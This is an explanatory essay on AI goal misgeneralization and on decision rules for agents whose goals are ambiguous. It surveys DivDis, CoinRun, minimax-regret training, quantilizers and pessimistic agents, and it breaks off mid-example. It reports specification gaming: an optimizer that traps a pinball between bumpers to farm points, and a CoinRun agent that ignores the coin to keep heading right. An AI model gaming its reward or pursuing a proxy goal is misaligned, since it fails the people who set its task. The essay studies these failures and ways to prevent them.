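The goal an agent learns in training has little to do with what its designers intended. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach an object of a certain color and shape in a maze, then trained most of them again with another object. They tested every agent on 276 pairs of objects to see which object it would go to. The choices were fairly consistent, and a single score for each object correctly predicted which of a new pair would be chosen more often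 89.73% of the time. Shape generally mattered more than color, goals from the first round persisted after the second, and reversing the two rounds could change the agent's final preferences considerably. An agent that learned to reach a red cross might therefore seek crosses or red things, depending on what its network learns easily and what it learned before. These were small agents in a toy setting, but most current AI systems also go through several stages of training.

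Such an agent is often confident even in unfamiliar cases. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) explains that when a model learns a false cue, it also bases its uncertainty on that cue, so it can be highly confident and wrong. This is a reason to deliberately construct other goals that fit the same training data.

### Heads that disagree

Lee, Yao and Finn's method, DivDis, uses a human-labeled dataset and an unlabeled one from the new setting, where features that occurred together in the labeled data sometimes occur separately. DivDis trains a neural network with several *heads*, which share most of the network but each give their own answer. Every head has to match the labels, and training also pushes the heads to give different answers on the unlabeled data.

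In their main example, the labeled images show cows on grass and camels on sand. The unlabeled images also include cows on sand and camels on grass.

| Image | Head that goes by animal | Head that goes by background |
|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass (labeled) | cow | cow |
| Camel on sand (labeled) | camel | camel |
| Cow on sand | cow | camel |
| Camel on grass | camel | cow |

Neither head makes a mistake on the labeled images. Ordinary training would produce only one of these classifiers, usually the one that relies on the more conspicuous feature. To get both, DivDis minimizes

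sum over heads of L_xent(fᵢ) + λ₁ × sum over pairs of L_MI(fᵢ, fⱼ) + λ₂ × sum over heads of L_reg(fᵢ)

where fᵢ is head number i, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the weights of the second and third terms. The first term, L_xent, is the usual penalty for wrong answers on labeled data. The other two use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which also appeared in de Blanc's procedure. If ŷᵢ is the answer of head i on an unlabeled image, then

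L_MI(fᵢ, fⱼ) = D_KL( p(ŷᵢ, ŷⱼ) ‖ p(ŷᵢ) × p(ŷⱼ) )

L_reg(fᵢ) = D_KL( p(ŷᵢ) ‖ p(y) )

L_MI is the *mutual information* between two heads, which measures how much one head's prediction reveals about the other's. Suppose the four kinds of image are equally common in the unlabeled data. If both heads classify by background, each prediction determines the other, and the mutual information is 1 bit. If one head classifies by animal and the other by background, knowing one prediction doesn't help you guess the other, and the mutual information is 0.

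Rewarding disagreement would work less well, because a head that always gave the opposite answer to the first one would disagree as much as possible while relying on the same feature. Its mutual information with the first head would again be 1 bit, so DivDis penalizes it. A head that called every unlabeled image a cow would avoid this penalty, because a constant answer carries no information. L_reg discourages this by keeping each head's proportion of cows and camels near an expected proportion p(y), such as the one in the labeled data.

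The second stage chooses a head. DivDis ranks the unlabeled images by how much the heads disagree, a person labels the top few, and DivDis keeps the head that gets the most right. In the example, labeling one image of a cow in the desert is enough. A person can also choose a head by looking at which part of an image each one relies on, which requires no new labels.

Lee, Yao and Finn tested DivDis on photographs of birds in which every training image of a waterbird had a water background and every training image of a landbird had a land background. They measured accuracy on the combination of bird and background that each classifier handled worst. DivDis scored 82.4%, while two networks trained separately, with no pressure to differ, scored 34.8%. In tests of this kind, DivDis with four labels from the new setting beat two other methods with 128. It did less well on celebrity portraits, where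 the false cue was only partly reliable. DivDis scored 55.0% on the worst group with or without group labels for tuning, while a rival method scored 81.1% with them and 40.6% without.

### The CoinRun experiment

An agent's candidates are rewards that it has to act on, whereas a classifier's are ways of sorting images. Armstrong and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had tried this kind of method on an agent that learns from rewards.

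CoinRun is a platform game. The agent starts at the far left of a level, has to avoid monsters and lava, and receives a reward of 1 for reaching the coin. In the training levels the coin was always at the right-hand end, so "get the coin" and "go to the right" earned the same reward. The researchers trained a standard agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 such levels and then tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in a random place.

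The standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, but an agent that keeps heading right will run into many coins by accident. To find out how many, the researchers wrote a baseline program that randomly alternates between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right. It got the coin in 55.50% of levels. The standard agent's extra 3.63 percentage points may have come from avoiding monsters and lava rather than from pursuing the coin. This fits its behavior in one level, where it jumped past the coin and kept jumping against the right-hand wall, with the coin in plain view behind it.

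After ordinary training, an agent using the Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation (ACE) explored 50 levels with moved coins and saved the first 50 steps of each, without receiving reward information. ACE compared these recordings with the rewarded and unrewarded situations from training and produced two candidate rewards, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. A "prudent" version maximized the average of the two. For the other version, a person looked at two images, each showing a situation that scored highly under one candidate, and picked the one with the intended goal. The agent then practiced for 100,000 steps on the new levels, using its own estimate of the chosen reward.

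| Agent | Guidance about the moved coins | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|---|
| Move-right baseline | none | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | none | 59.13% |
| Prudent ACE agent | unlabeled recordings | 65.42% |
| ACE agent | unlabeled recordings and one human choice | 71.70% |

Armstrong and colleagues describe the last result as a more than fourfold improvement on the standard agent, based on margins over the baseline of 16.20 and 3.63 points. In the level where the standard agent got stuck at the wall, the ACE agent turned back for the coin, so it seems to have pursued the intended goal.

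The human choice provides a single bit of information only because ACE had already reduced the possible goals to two. That reduction is the difficult step, but ACE was proprietary, and the paper describes its inputs and outputs without explaining how it works. Outsiders therefore could not check how often it produces a useless pair of candidates, whether its designers adjusted it with the right answer in mind, or what it would do in a game with five plausible goals.

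The comparison has other gaps. No agent trained with the true reward on the moved-coin levels, so it is unclear how many of the remaining 28.30% were simply too hard. The ACE agent also practiced on the new kind of level, while the standard agent did not. This practice was short compared with 200 million steps, but a fairer test would have let the standard agent practice there too, with a reward for going right. The results are good evidence that an agent can recover the intended goal in one game when someone chooses between two candidates, but they don't justify the paper's subtitle, "Solving Goal Misgeneralisation".

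### How much depends on the unlabeled data

Aligned AI also published a test for image classifiers in *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization*. Each image in its HappyFaces collection shows a face with a word written across it. In the labeled images, smiling faces always carry the word "HAPPY" and the others always carry "SAD". The unlabeled images include all four combinations of expression and word. An algorithm has to produce two classifiers, one for expressions and one for words, without any indication of which unlabeled images are mismatched.

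The *mix rate* is the share of mismatched images, and the task gets harder as the mix rate falls. The benchmark records the lowest mix rate at which both classifiers are right more than 90% of the time, and the average performance for mix rates from 0 to 30%. A score of 75% is easy to reach, since two classifiers that both read the words would get every word right and half the expressions. The company's method, unpublished at the time, scored 92.5% at a mix rate of 10% and averaged 0.903 over the full range.

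DivDis works best at a mix rate of about 50% because its loss penalizes mutual information between the classifiers. At 50%, the expression classifier and the word classifier are independent. At 10%, they agree on 90% of the unlabeled images, and their mutual information is about 0.53 bits if both words are equally common. DivDis then penalizes the correct pair of classifiers and may prefer a wrong pair whose predictions are more independent.

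Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, found the same sensitivity when they compared DivDis with D-BAT, a rival method that rewards outright disagreement. DivDis did best when the false cue was right for half of the unlabeled images, and D-BAT did best when the cue was wrong for all of them. Under other conditions, accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points. Using the second-best network and pretraining instead of the best lowered accuracy by up to 20 points. Changing only the unlabeled data could make one type of network succeed and another do no better than chance, or the reverse.

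They also saw no meaningful benefit from using more than two heads. This is discouraging, because a coarse goal may have many readings, and the second stage can only choose among those the first stage produced. Lee, Yao and Finn had reported that 20 heads could cover the full range of straight-line boundaries in a simple two-dimensional problem, but that result evidently doesn't carry over to images.

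A later method keeps many more heads and weights them instead of selecting one. *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting* (Lee, Williams and colleagues, 2024) applies it to reward models, which score an AI system's answers according to human preferences. Adding 100 heads to a model with 2 billion parameters made it only 0.03% larger. Given a few examples from a particular user, the method weights each head in proportion to exp(−its total error on those examples). The heads differ mainly because they start from different random settings, and they are not explicitly trained to disagree.

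The researchers tested this on two sets of preferences that often conflict, one for helpful answers and one for harmless ones. With equal weights, the heads agreed with the harmlessness preferences 50.90% of the time, which is about chance. Reweighting raised this to 57.66%, but a model trained directly on those preferences reached 73.30%. The method improved accuracy by 20% across 32 other personalization tasks. Its designers acknowledge that it cannot recover a goal that no combination of the heads represents.

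An agent at a plant that stocks heavy water would face the same limits. Even if it could weigh what it pumps, it would need unlabeled records that include some tanks of heavy water, preferably many.

### Training on the cases that separate the candidates

Training can also separate a proxy goal from the intended one by including situations where the two call for different behavior. A few such situations may be enough. Langosco and colleagues (2022) found that moving the coin in 2% of CoinRun's training levels prevented goal misgeneralization. But designers usually don't know what the proxy is, and the useful situations may be rare. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies how to find them automatically.

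One of their examples is a mouse that looks for cheese in a maze. The cheese is nearly always in the top left corner, so "go to the corner" is a proxy for "go to the cheese". Each maze is a level θ, and V_R(π; θ) is the reward R that policy π can expect to collect there. A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is best for the proxy R′ is also best for the true goal R:

argmax V_R′(π; θ) ⊆ argmax V_R(π; θ)

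A level is *C-distinguishing* if some policy that is best for R′ falls short of the best possible result for R by more than C. A maze with the cheese in the corner is non-distinguishing. Most mazes with the cheese elsewhere are distinguishing, because a mouse following a policy that is best for R′ could go to the corner and stay there without reaching the cheese.

Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training and β the share after deployment, with all other levels non-distinguishing. Rewards run from 0 to 1. The first theorem concerns ordinary training, which maximizes the average reward over the training levels. No real training process is perfect, so suppose it finds some policy within ε of the best average. If α ≤ ε, there is a policy π that is perfect for the proxy after deployment and satisfies both

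V_R(π; training) ≥ best possible − ε

V_R(π; deployment) < best possible − βC

The theorem holds because a policy that pursues the proxy loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in the others, so its average loss in training is at most α. For example, with α = ε = 0.01, β = 1 and C = 0.9, the policy loses at most 0.01 in training but more than 0.9 after deployment. The theorem shows that training could produce such a policy, but not that it will.

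The second theorem is about *regret*, the shortfall between what a policy achieves and the best it could have achieved:

G_R(π; θ) = max over π′ of V_R(π′; θ) − V_R(π; θ)

In minimax-regret training, an adversary chooses the levels where the agent's regret is highest, and the agent learns to reduce it. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary moves the cheese away from the corner until ignoring it becomes costly. According to the theorem, any policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest possible satisfies

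V_R(π; deployment) ≥ best possible − ε

for every mixture of levels the adversary could have chosen. An agent that can observe the whole level could in principle act perfectly in each one, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is 0. A policy within ε of that loses at most ε anywhere. The guarantee is stronger than anything available for ordinary training because its condition is more demanding, as it limits the shortfall in the worst case and not only on average. It becomes weaker if the agent cannot see everything relevant about the level.

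Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in three grid worlds, varying the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10% and also testing 0% and 100%. In the first world, the cheese was usually in the corner. In the second, it was usually on a dish, and the proxy was to reach the dish. In the third, most training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key made sense, while the test levels had 10 keys and 3 chests.

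Ordinary training went wrong in the corner and key worlds unless about 10% of the training levels were distinguishing, but 1% was enough in the dish world. All the regret-based methods succeeded in the corner world at 1%, and some succeeded with less. The best one made small changes to difficult levels and calculated the exact regret with a graph algorithm. It remained robust in all three worlds at every share above zero, down to one level in 100,000.

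Nobody can calculate regret exactly outside a toy world. When the same method estimated the best possible reward from the agent's own experience, it did worse than ordinary training in the key world. Agents seldom score highly by chance when there are few chests, so the method underestimated the best possible reward in those levels, and therefore the regret. Methods that could only replay levels they had already met also failed when levels that distinguished the goals were too rare.

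The approach also assumes that the true reward is available in the distinguishing levels. This is reasonable for a mouse in a simulator, where a program can check whether it has reached the cheese. With a coarse goal, the distinguishing cases are often ones its author never considered. An adversary might present the water agent with a tank of heavy water, but someone would still have to decide how many points it was worth. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest that later methods could treat the goal as uncertain in rare cases. Their definition of a distinguishing level might help, since it requires only two reward functions, neither of which has to be the true one. An agent with two candidate reward functions could search for a level that distinguishes them and show it to its principal.

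If no available situation separates the candidate goals, more data of the same kind may not help. In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) analyzed systems that look for a relationship that holds across several training environments. Their measure γ is how much the false cue varies between environments. If γ is 0, even unlimited data may not identify the right relationship. In one class of problems where it is identifiable, the amount of data required is proportional to 1/γ², so doubling γ cuts it to a quarter. A few very different environments can therefore be more useful than many similar ones. In some constructed cases, an exhaustive search would find the right relationship but no fast algorithm would, if an unproven assumption about computational difficulty holds.

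### The limits of simplicity

Endless goals fit any finite set of examples, as Goodman's "grue" showed, so a skeptic can object that a method that returns only two leaves out nearly all of them. Lee, Yao and Finn reduce the number by treating two classifiers as the same if they agree on every unlabeled example. But ten ambiguous images with two possible labels each still allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. If all of these were serious candidates, a label for one image would give no information about the other nine. The methods work because neural networks tend to learn features that apply to many images at once. This is a kind of preference for simplicity, so the skeptic can still ask whether simplicity is a reliable guide to the right goal.

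Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that favoring simple explanations isn't enough to infer what people want from their behavior. They suppose that an observer already knows a person's policy π, meaning what the person would do in every situation. The observer wants to explain π as the result of a reward R, which represents what the person wants, and a *planner* p, which turns wants into actions and includes all the person's biases. A planner and reward fit if p(R) = π. Every reward fits with some planner, because a planner could ignore the reward and output π.

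The natural response is to choose the simplest pair, measured by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Armstrong and Mindermann show that three absurd pairs are about as simple as any pair can be:

- a planner that always outputs π, with a reward of zero for everything
- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever π does and 0 for anything else
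- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the negative of the reward just described.

Any pair that fits must contain enough information to reproduce π, and these pairs contain little else. A realistic account of a person would be longer because it has to specify many biases and their strengths, though this is an argument from the complexity of human psychology, not a proof. Every sensible pair also has an opposite that produces the same behavior and is nearly as simple. A gardener who wants living plants and is fairly good at keeping them alive acts exactly like one who wants dead plants and is equally bad at killing them. An observer who prefers short explanations has almost no reason to choose the first explanation over the second.

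The result doesn't apply directly to CoinRun or DivDis, where systems learn from rewards or labels. The reward for reaching the coin rules out the hypothesis that coins are bad, and the label "cow" on a picture of a cow rules out the reversed classifier. Simplicity can help narrow down the goals that remain, but it is still a poor guide for choosing among them. Armstrong and colleagues blame goal misgeneralization on AI systems' tendency to select the simplest goal that fits, and in CoinRun that tendency led to the wrong goal.

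Another option is to limit the list to proxy rewards that are sufficiently correlated with the true one. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains a policy against the whole set of such rewards, but someone has to decide how much correlation is sufficient.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring what people want requires *normative assumptions*, meaning assumptions about wants and rationality that no amount of observation can supply. People often agree when they judge one another's preferences, so they presumably share some of these assumptions.

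The methods for producing candidates also depend on designers' choices that the training data doesn't determine. One reader of the HappyFaces announcement asked how to stop contestants from cropping each image to show one classifier only the face and the other only the word. Aligned AI replied that this would be cheating, because contestants would be using their own knowledge of which features mattered. Another reader agreed about the contest but said that a customer buying a safety system would want that kind of knowledge in it. Designers already supply some of it when they choose the network, the number of heads and the unlabeled data. For example, if they give the water agent a scale and include some heavy tanks in its records, they have already guessed that the difference might matter.

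## Acting before the meaning is settled

An agent that has found two candidate refinements of "water" may have to fill the tanks before anyone tells it which one is right. It then needs a rule for choosing between acts that score differently under the two candidates. The prudent CoinRun agent's rule was to maximize the average of its two candidate rewards. An agent following a *conservative rule* prefers acts that are acceptable under all or most of the candidates, even if another act does better on average.

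### Three rules for the water case

In the payoff table for the water case, making all light water has a value of 10 if the principal meant light water and −2 if the principal meant heavy water. The corresponding values are −5 and 4 for making all heavy water, and 6 and 3 for making a mixture. Making nothing has a value of 0 either way. The probability that the principal meant light water is 0.8.

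The agent can score each act by its expected value, its worst result under either candidate, or its largest regret. For example, if the principal meant heavy water, choosing all light water has a regret of 6, because it is worth −2 and all heavy water would have been worth 4.

| Act | Expected value | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make all light water | 7.6 | −2 | 6 |
| Make all heavy water | −3.2 | −5 | 15 |
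| Make a mixture | 5.4 | 3 | 4 |
| Make nothing | 0 | 0 | 10 |

An agent that maximizes expected value makes all light water. An agent that maximizes its worst-case value makes the mixture, and so does one that minimizes its largest regret. If the plant cannot make a mixture, the worst-case agent makes nothing, since either pure option could turn out worse than an empty tank. The regret-minimizing agent makes all light water, because an empty tank would forgo 10 if light water was right.

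Neither cautious rule uses the probability of 0.8, so a very unlikely candidate can determine the choice. Suppose the agent adds a third candidate, with a probability of 0.0001, under which the principal wanted the tanks left empty and any filled tank is worth −10. The expected values change by less than 0.01, but the worst-case agent now makes nothing even when a mixture is available. Endless candidates fit any coarse goal, so a worst-case rule needs some way to exclude candidates, or the agent would never act.

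The regret rule has a different weakness, in that an option the agent rejects can still change its choice among the others. Suppose the plant could also make a purified heavy water, worth 20 if heavy is right and −20 if light is right. Its largest regret is 30, so the agent rejects it. But adding this option raises the best possible result if heavy is right from 4 to 20. The largest regret then becomes 17 for the mixture and 16 for ordinary heavy water, so the agent switches from the mixture to ordinary heavy water.

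An agent can also take a position between these extremes by comparing acts at a chosen percentile of their possible results. *Quantile Maximization in Decision Theory* (Rostek, 2010) analyzes a family of such rules, ranging from the worst case to the best case. In the water case, an agent that compares the acts at their 10th percentile makes the mixture, and one that compares their medians makes all light water. The choice flips at the 20th percentile because heavy has a probability of 0.2.

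### Putting the candidates on one scale

The results so far depend on the light and heavy columns sharing a scale. Multiplying every entry in the heavy column by ten changes the expected values to 4 for all light, 4 for all heavy, 10.8 for the mixture and 0 for nothing. The agent now makes the mixture, although its probabilities and the ranking of acts under each candidate are unchanged. It switches from all light to the mixture at a factor of 3.2, and to all heavy above 44. The instruction "fill the tanks with water" doesn't specify which factor to use.

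Regret also depends on the factor. Without a mixture, multiplying the heavy column by ten changes the regret agent's choice from all light to all heavy. This change doesn't affect the worst-case agent, because the mixture is the only act with a positive value in both columns, whatever the factor. But the worst-case agent's choice does depend on the zero point. Adding 10 to every entry in the heavy column raises the worst case for all light water to 8, above the mixture's 6, so the worst-case agent switches to all light. It doesn't affect the other two rules, because it doesn't change how much better one act is than another.

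Armstrong has suggested maximizing a sum of logarithms, log(R₁) + log(R₂), where R₁ and R₂ are the candidate rewards. This solves half of the problem, because multiplying R₂ by ten adds log(10) to the score of every act and so doesn't change the choice. Maximizing the sum is the same as maximizing the product R₁ × R₂, which is low if either reward is close to zero, so the agent has a strong reason to provide some of what each candidate rewards. In Armstrong's example, an AI that learned from videos of happy people cannot tell whether to make people happy or to make videos of happy people. With this rule, it would do a lot of both.

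The zero point still matters. The logarithm of a negative number is undefined, so in the original water table the rule can score only the mixture, with a product of 18. After adding 10 to the heavy column, all light water scores 10 × 8 = 80 and the mixture 6 × 13 = 78, so the agent switches to all light water. The rule also gives resources to mistaken candidates. If each reward is proportional to the resources spent on it, two candidates get half each, and the AI spends half its resources on videos that nobody wanted. If it multiplies each logarithm by the candidate's probability, the shares equal the probabilities, so weights of 0.9 and 0.1 would produce the 90-to-10 split between heavy and light water that Bensinger described.

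Another remedy rescales each column so that its worst entry is 0 and its best is 1. All light water then has an expected value of 0.80 and the mixture 0.75, so the agent still makes all light. The margin is smaller than before, and the mixture has the higher expected value whenever the probability of light is below about 0.76, compared with 0.56 in the original table. Rescaling treats every candidate as if equally much were at stake, which is often wrong, because one reading of an instruction may concern people's lives and another only their convenience.

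The agent can do better if both candidates matter because they serve the same purpose. If the gardener cares about living plants, the agent can express both columns as numbers of living plants. If the rival concepts have no common purpose, the instruction leaves the scale open too.

### Inverse reward design

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, proposed a way to obtain the candidates and their probabilities from a single written reward. The agent treats that reward as evidence about what the designer wanted, given the situations the designer had in mind. It assumes that

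P(written reward given true reward) ∝ exp(s × average true reward of the behavior that the written reward produces in training)

where s is larger the more skilled the agent takes the designer to be. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible true reward. If two true rewards would have recommended the same behavior in training, the written reward provides no reason to prefer either, even if it exactly matches one of them.

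The test was a grid world called Lavaland. The designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass, and writes a reward for a map that is 70% dirt and 30% grass. The robot then works on maps that are 5% lava. Suppose it considers values of −10, 0 and 10 for a square of lava. The training map has no lava, so all three values fit it and stay equally probable.

This uncertainty alone does not keep the robot out of the lava. The three values average 0, so an agent that maximizes expected reward would treat the lava square as if it were certainly worth 0 and take a shortcut across it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had the robot maximize its reward under the worst candidate in a sample, so the square counts as −10 and the robot goes around it.

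In the simple versions of Lavaland, the robot reliably avoided the lava. In one of them, it had two sensors that agreed in training, but one read lava as the target and the other read it as grass. The robot went to a target that both sensors identified. In a harder version, it had no lava detector, only 50 numbers describing each square. It did nearly as well when the written reward was a function of those numbers. It did worse when a classifier first labeled each square as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier labeled some lava squares as targets.

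The zero point caused trouble here as well. If the designers happened to describe one of two actions with all zeros, a robot planning for the worst case would choose that action unless the other was better under every candidate reward. The experiments compared measuring rewards relative to the robot's starting position, the average conditions in training, and the other available paths. Average training conditions worked best, perhaps because the test maps were similar to the training map.

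For the water agent, inverse reward design would give heavy water a wide range of possible values, since no tank in training contained any. Worst-case planning would then avoid heavy water, which is right for the greenhouse but wrong for the reactor. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot avoids good surprises as well as bad ones and would walk around a giant pot of gold. The method also works only if one of the possible rewards it considers is close to the true one. They considered only weighted sums of features, and if the robot had described terrain by its red, green and blue values, probably no weighted sum of those values would have expressed what the designer wanted.

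### Narrow concepts and familiar outcomes

An agent can also be cautious about what it counts as an instance of its goal by using a conservative concept, one that is simple and covers as little as possible. *Conservative concept*, an article from the explanatory website Arbital, illustrates this with numbers. If the confirmed instances are 3, 5, 13 and 19, the simplest concept that fits may be "odd numbers", which also admits −1 and 9⁹⁹⁹. "Odd numbers between 3 and 19" is nearly as simple and much narrower, and "prime numbers between 3 and 19" is narrower still. "Only 3, 5, 13 and 19" is useless because it admits nothing new.

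The article applies this to an AI that has to make a burrito after seeing five burritos and five other objects. The simplest rule that separates them does not exclude poison, because none of the examples involved poison. Adding a burrito poisoned with botulinum to the other objects would not necessarily teach the AI to avoid ricin. A narrow concept would exclude both poisons, as long as the five original burritos contained neither. The same caution can apply to plans. The AI would then buy and cook ingredients rather than assemble a burrito from molecules, and would flag any unusual step for a person to check.

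Taylor et al. (2016) describe the same problem with an AI that learns to make screwdrivers from 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects. It should make a fairly average screwdriver, not a tiny one that is cheaper to produce. They suggest that the conservative concept could consist of everything that is unambiguously a screwdriver. KWIK ("knows what it knows") learning does something similar. It keeps every hypothesis that is still plausible, answers only when they all agree, and otherwise asks for a label. With this approach, the water agent would fill tanks only with what every candidate refinement accepts as water. But efficient KWIK methods exist only for simple sets of hypotheses, and their guarantees require one of the hypotheses to be correct.

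How well a narrow concept works depends on the features it uses. An AI that classifies burritos by shape and color can draw a very narrow boundary and still include a poisoned one. The Arbital article also warns that a powerful optimizer might find a dangerous instance inside a narrow concept. Taylor et al. are unsure whether there is a single natural notion of a conservative concept.

Armstrong's *feature-preserving reward* applies similar caution to the whole state of the world. An AI that has learned to tell happy people from sad ones might replace people with cheerful robots, because everyone in its training data was human and it never learned that this mattered. Armstrong's remedy uses the probabilities Q that the agent's model assigned to environments in training. In its simplest form, the agent maximizes

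R(e) + α × log Q(e)

where e is an environment and α sets the strength of the penalty. For an environment that had a one-in-a-million chance of occurring in training, log Q(e) is about −13.8, so the agent needs a large gain in R to justify bringing it about. Armstrong's first formula multiplied log Q(e) by the gap between R(e) and the highest training reward. This removes the penalty when the gap is zero, so a strange world with the maximum reward would escape it. The sum does not have this fault.

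As Armstrong says, such a penalty is almost certainly too strict. If time is one of the features, everything that happens after training is unfamiliar. The penalty also counts against a plan any people who differ from those in the training data. The designer can exempt certain features or allow two of them to vary separately. For example, a medical AI might learn from healthy people, who all have working digestion and an active brain, and its designer might want it to protect brain activity even if digestion fails. But a designer who can list the right exemptions has already done much of the work of refining the goal.

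### Staying close to what people do

A *quantilizer*, proposed by Jessica Taylor, limits how hard an agent pursues a score that may be wrong. MIRI, the research institute where Taylor worked, summarizes the method in *New paper* (2015). The agent starts from a base distribution over actions, such as how likely a person would be to take each one. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top 10%, or some other fraction q.

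The guarantee follows from a simple fact. A quantilizer never takes an action more than 1/q times as often as the base distribution would. If each action has some hidden cost that is never negative, then

expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost of the base distribution

Suppose people at a water plant take a ruinous action once in 100,000 decisions. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 would take it at most once in 1,000 decisions. An agent that maximized its score would take it every time if the score mistakenly ranked that action first.

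Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, examined the assumption about hidden costs. A stated reward may omit benefits as well as harms. Suppose half of people's actions have a hidden value of 1,000 and the other half have a hidden value of −1,000. Imitating people is fine, because the average is 0. But if the harmful half scores higher on the stated reward, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 chooses only harmful actions. Carey proved that quantilizing gives the best guarantee when hidden benefits have an upper limit, but that without that limit it gives no guarantee and pure imitation is best.

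Carey also compared quantilizers with imitation and ordinary optimization in three simulated tasks where the stated reward differed from the real aim. Optimization failed in all three. In a pinball game, for example, the optimizer trapped the ball between two bumpers to collect points indefinitely. Quantilizers beat the optimizers in every task, but they clearly beat imitation only in one, which involved a hopping robot, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. One of those two was pinball, the only task that met the theorem's condition. The likely reason is that a real quantilizer has to learn the base distribution from a limited number of recordings, 380 for pinball. These results support quantilizing over unrestrained optimization, but they give little evidence that it improves on imitating people.

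Taylor et al. call choosing the base distribution the main difficulty, since a random action from it has to be safe while a random action from its top 1% has to solve the task. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* considers using a model that generates human-like plans as the base distribution. One plan sampled from it is no more powerful than a random good person, so it is very unlikely to take over the world or to solve a problem in quantum chemistry. The agent has to sample more widely to get rarer achievements, which also makes rare disasters more likely. Long tasks increase the risk further. If an agent quantilizes each of five steps separately with q = 0.1, a harmful sequence can become up to 10⁵ = 100,000 times as likely as under the base distribution.

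According to a comment on *Explained simply quantilizers*, current training on human feedback already uses a related idea by penalizing a language model for moving too far from its base model. The comment also suggests sampling N actions and taking the best as a simpler substitute for a quantilizer. This makes any action at most N times as likely as it would be in a single sample.

If the plant's staff nearly always make light water, a quantilizer that copies them will usually do the same, without needing to determine what "water" means. Their usual practice is a good guide to the goal when the principal wants what they usually make.

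### Pessimistic agents

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealized pessimistic agent with a large set of world-models, each of which predicts the agent's observations and rewards. At each step, the agent selects models, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds a chosen number β. It then follows the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across those models. In the water case, an agent applying this rule to its two candidates with β = 0.7 would consider only light and make all light water. With β = 0.9, it would consider both and make the mixture.

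The agent also has a mentor, who may be a person. It lets the mentor decide if the mentor seems likely to do much better than the agent's pessimistic estimate of how well it would do itself, or if that estimate is zero. Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of it asking the mentor falls to zero.

Their main safety result concerns events that have never happened, such as a catastrophe that nobody knows how to define. Call the event E. With a probability of at least

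1 − (1 − β) / (c × w)

the agent never takes an action that makes E happen for the first time. Here w is the prior probability of the true world-model. The proof uses a second model, identical to the true one except that every reward is zero once E has happened, and c is this model's prior probability divided by w. As long as E has not happened, the two models make the same predictions, so no evidence can lower the second relative to the first. If β is high enough, the second model stays among those the agent considers, and every plan that causes E has a worst case of zero. The agent does something else or asks the mentor.

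The required β can be very close to 1. If c is 0.001 and w is 0.01, a 99% guarantee needs β = 0.9999999. In a forum post about the paper, michaelcohen (2020) wrote that it was unclear how useful the agent would be at a level of pessimism people could trust, and that the agent requires far too much computation. The theorem also assumes that the agent's set of models includes the true one. It directly covers only actions that cause E immediately. "Taking an action that will probably lead to E" is also an event, but a more complex one, so it may need a higher β or fall outside the theorem.

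Precedent is an imperfect guide to a coarse goal for the same reason that custom is. The theorem applies equally to unprecedented events that the principal would welcome. If nobody at the plant has ever made heavy water, a sufficiently pessimistic agent would probably leave the first batch to its mentor, even if the customer has a reactor.

### Evidence already in the room

Some preferences are missing from an instruction because the world already satisfies them. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) proposed that an agent should infer these preferences from the state in which it finds its surroundings, which is evidence about what people want because they have arranged those surroundings to suit themselves. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) gives the example of a robot that can reach its goal by a paved path or across a carpet.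 If the carpet is pristine, people have presumably been avoiding it, and the robot should too. The robot can infer this without a record of anyone avoiding the carpet, by averaging over the possible pasts that would have produced the present room.

Shah and colleagues tested an algorithm in small environments designed to illustrate the idea. The algorithm inferred which side effects to avoid and how people liked things arranged. The inference depends on people having had a choice. A greenhouse contains light water because rivers do, and it lacks heavy water mostly because heavy water is expensive and few gardeners have heard of it. An agent that treated every feature of the present as a preference would preserve accidental ones, including those that people dislike but have not been able to change.

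In *Inferring the Unspoken* (2025), an agent receives a vague instruction such as "Prepare an apple" and a few unlabeled demonstrations of how a particular person behaves, given as videos or lists of actions. Each demonstration may show several habits, so the agent has to work out which one is relevant to the apple. It selects the most probable preference, then the most probable action given that preference. This is efficient when mistakes are minor, such as a badly cut apple. But because the agent discards the less probable preferences, it would act the same whether it was 51% or 99% sure, and no conservative rule could use the difference.

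### Acts that cannot be undone

Even an agent with no special aversion to risk has a reason to avoid irreversible acts if it expects to learn more. Suppose the water agent can seal the tanks after filling them, which adds 0.5 to the value of the water under either candidate but makes it impossible to change. If it leaves them open and later learns that the principal meant heavy, it can replace the light water at a cost of 1 and end up with 4 − 1 = 3 instead of −2. If it is certain to learn which water was right, the expected values of filling the tanks with light water are

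sealed: 0.8 × 10.5 + 0.2 × (−1.5) = 8.1

open: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 3 = 8.6

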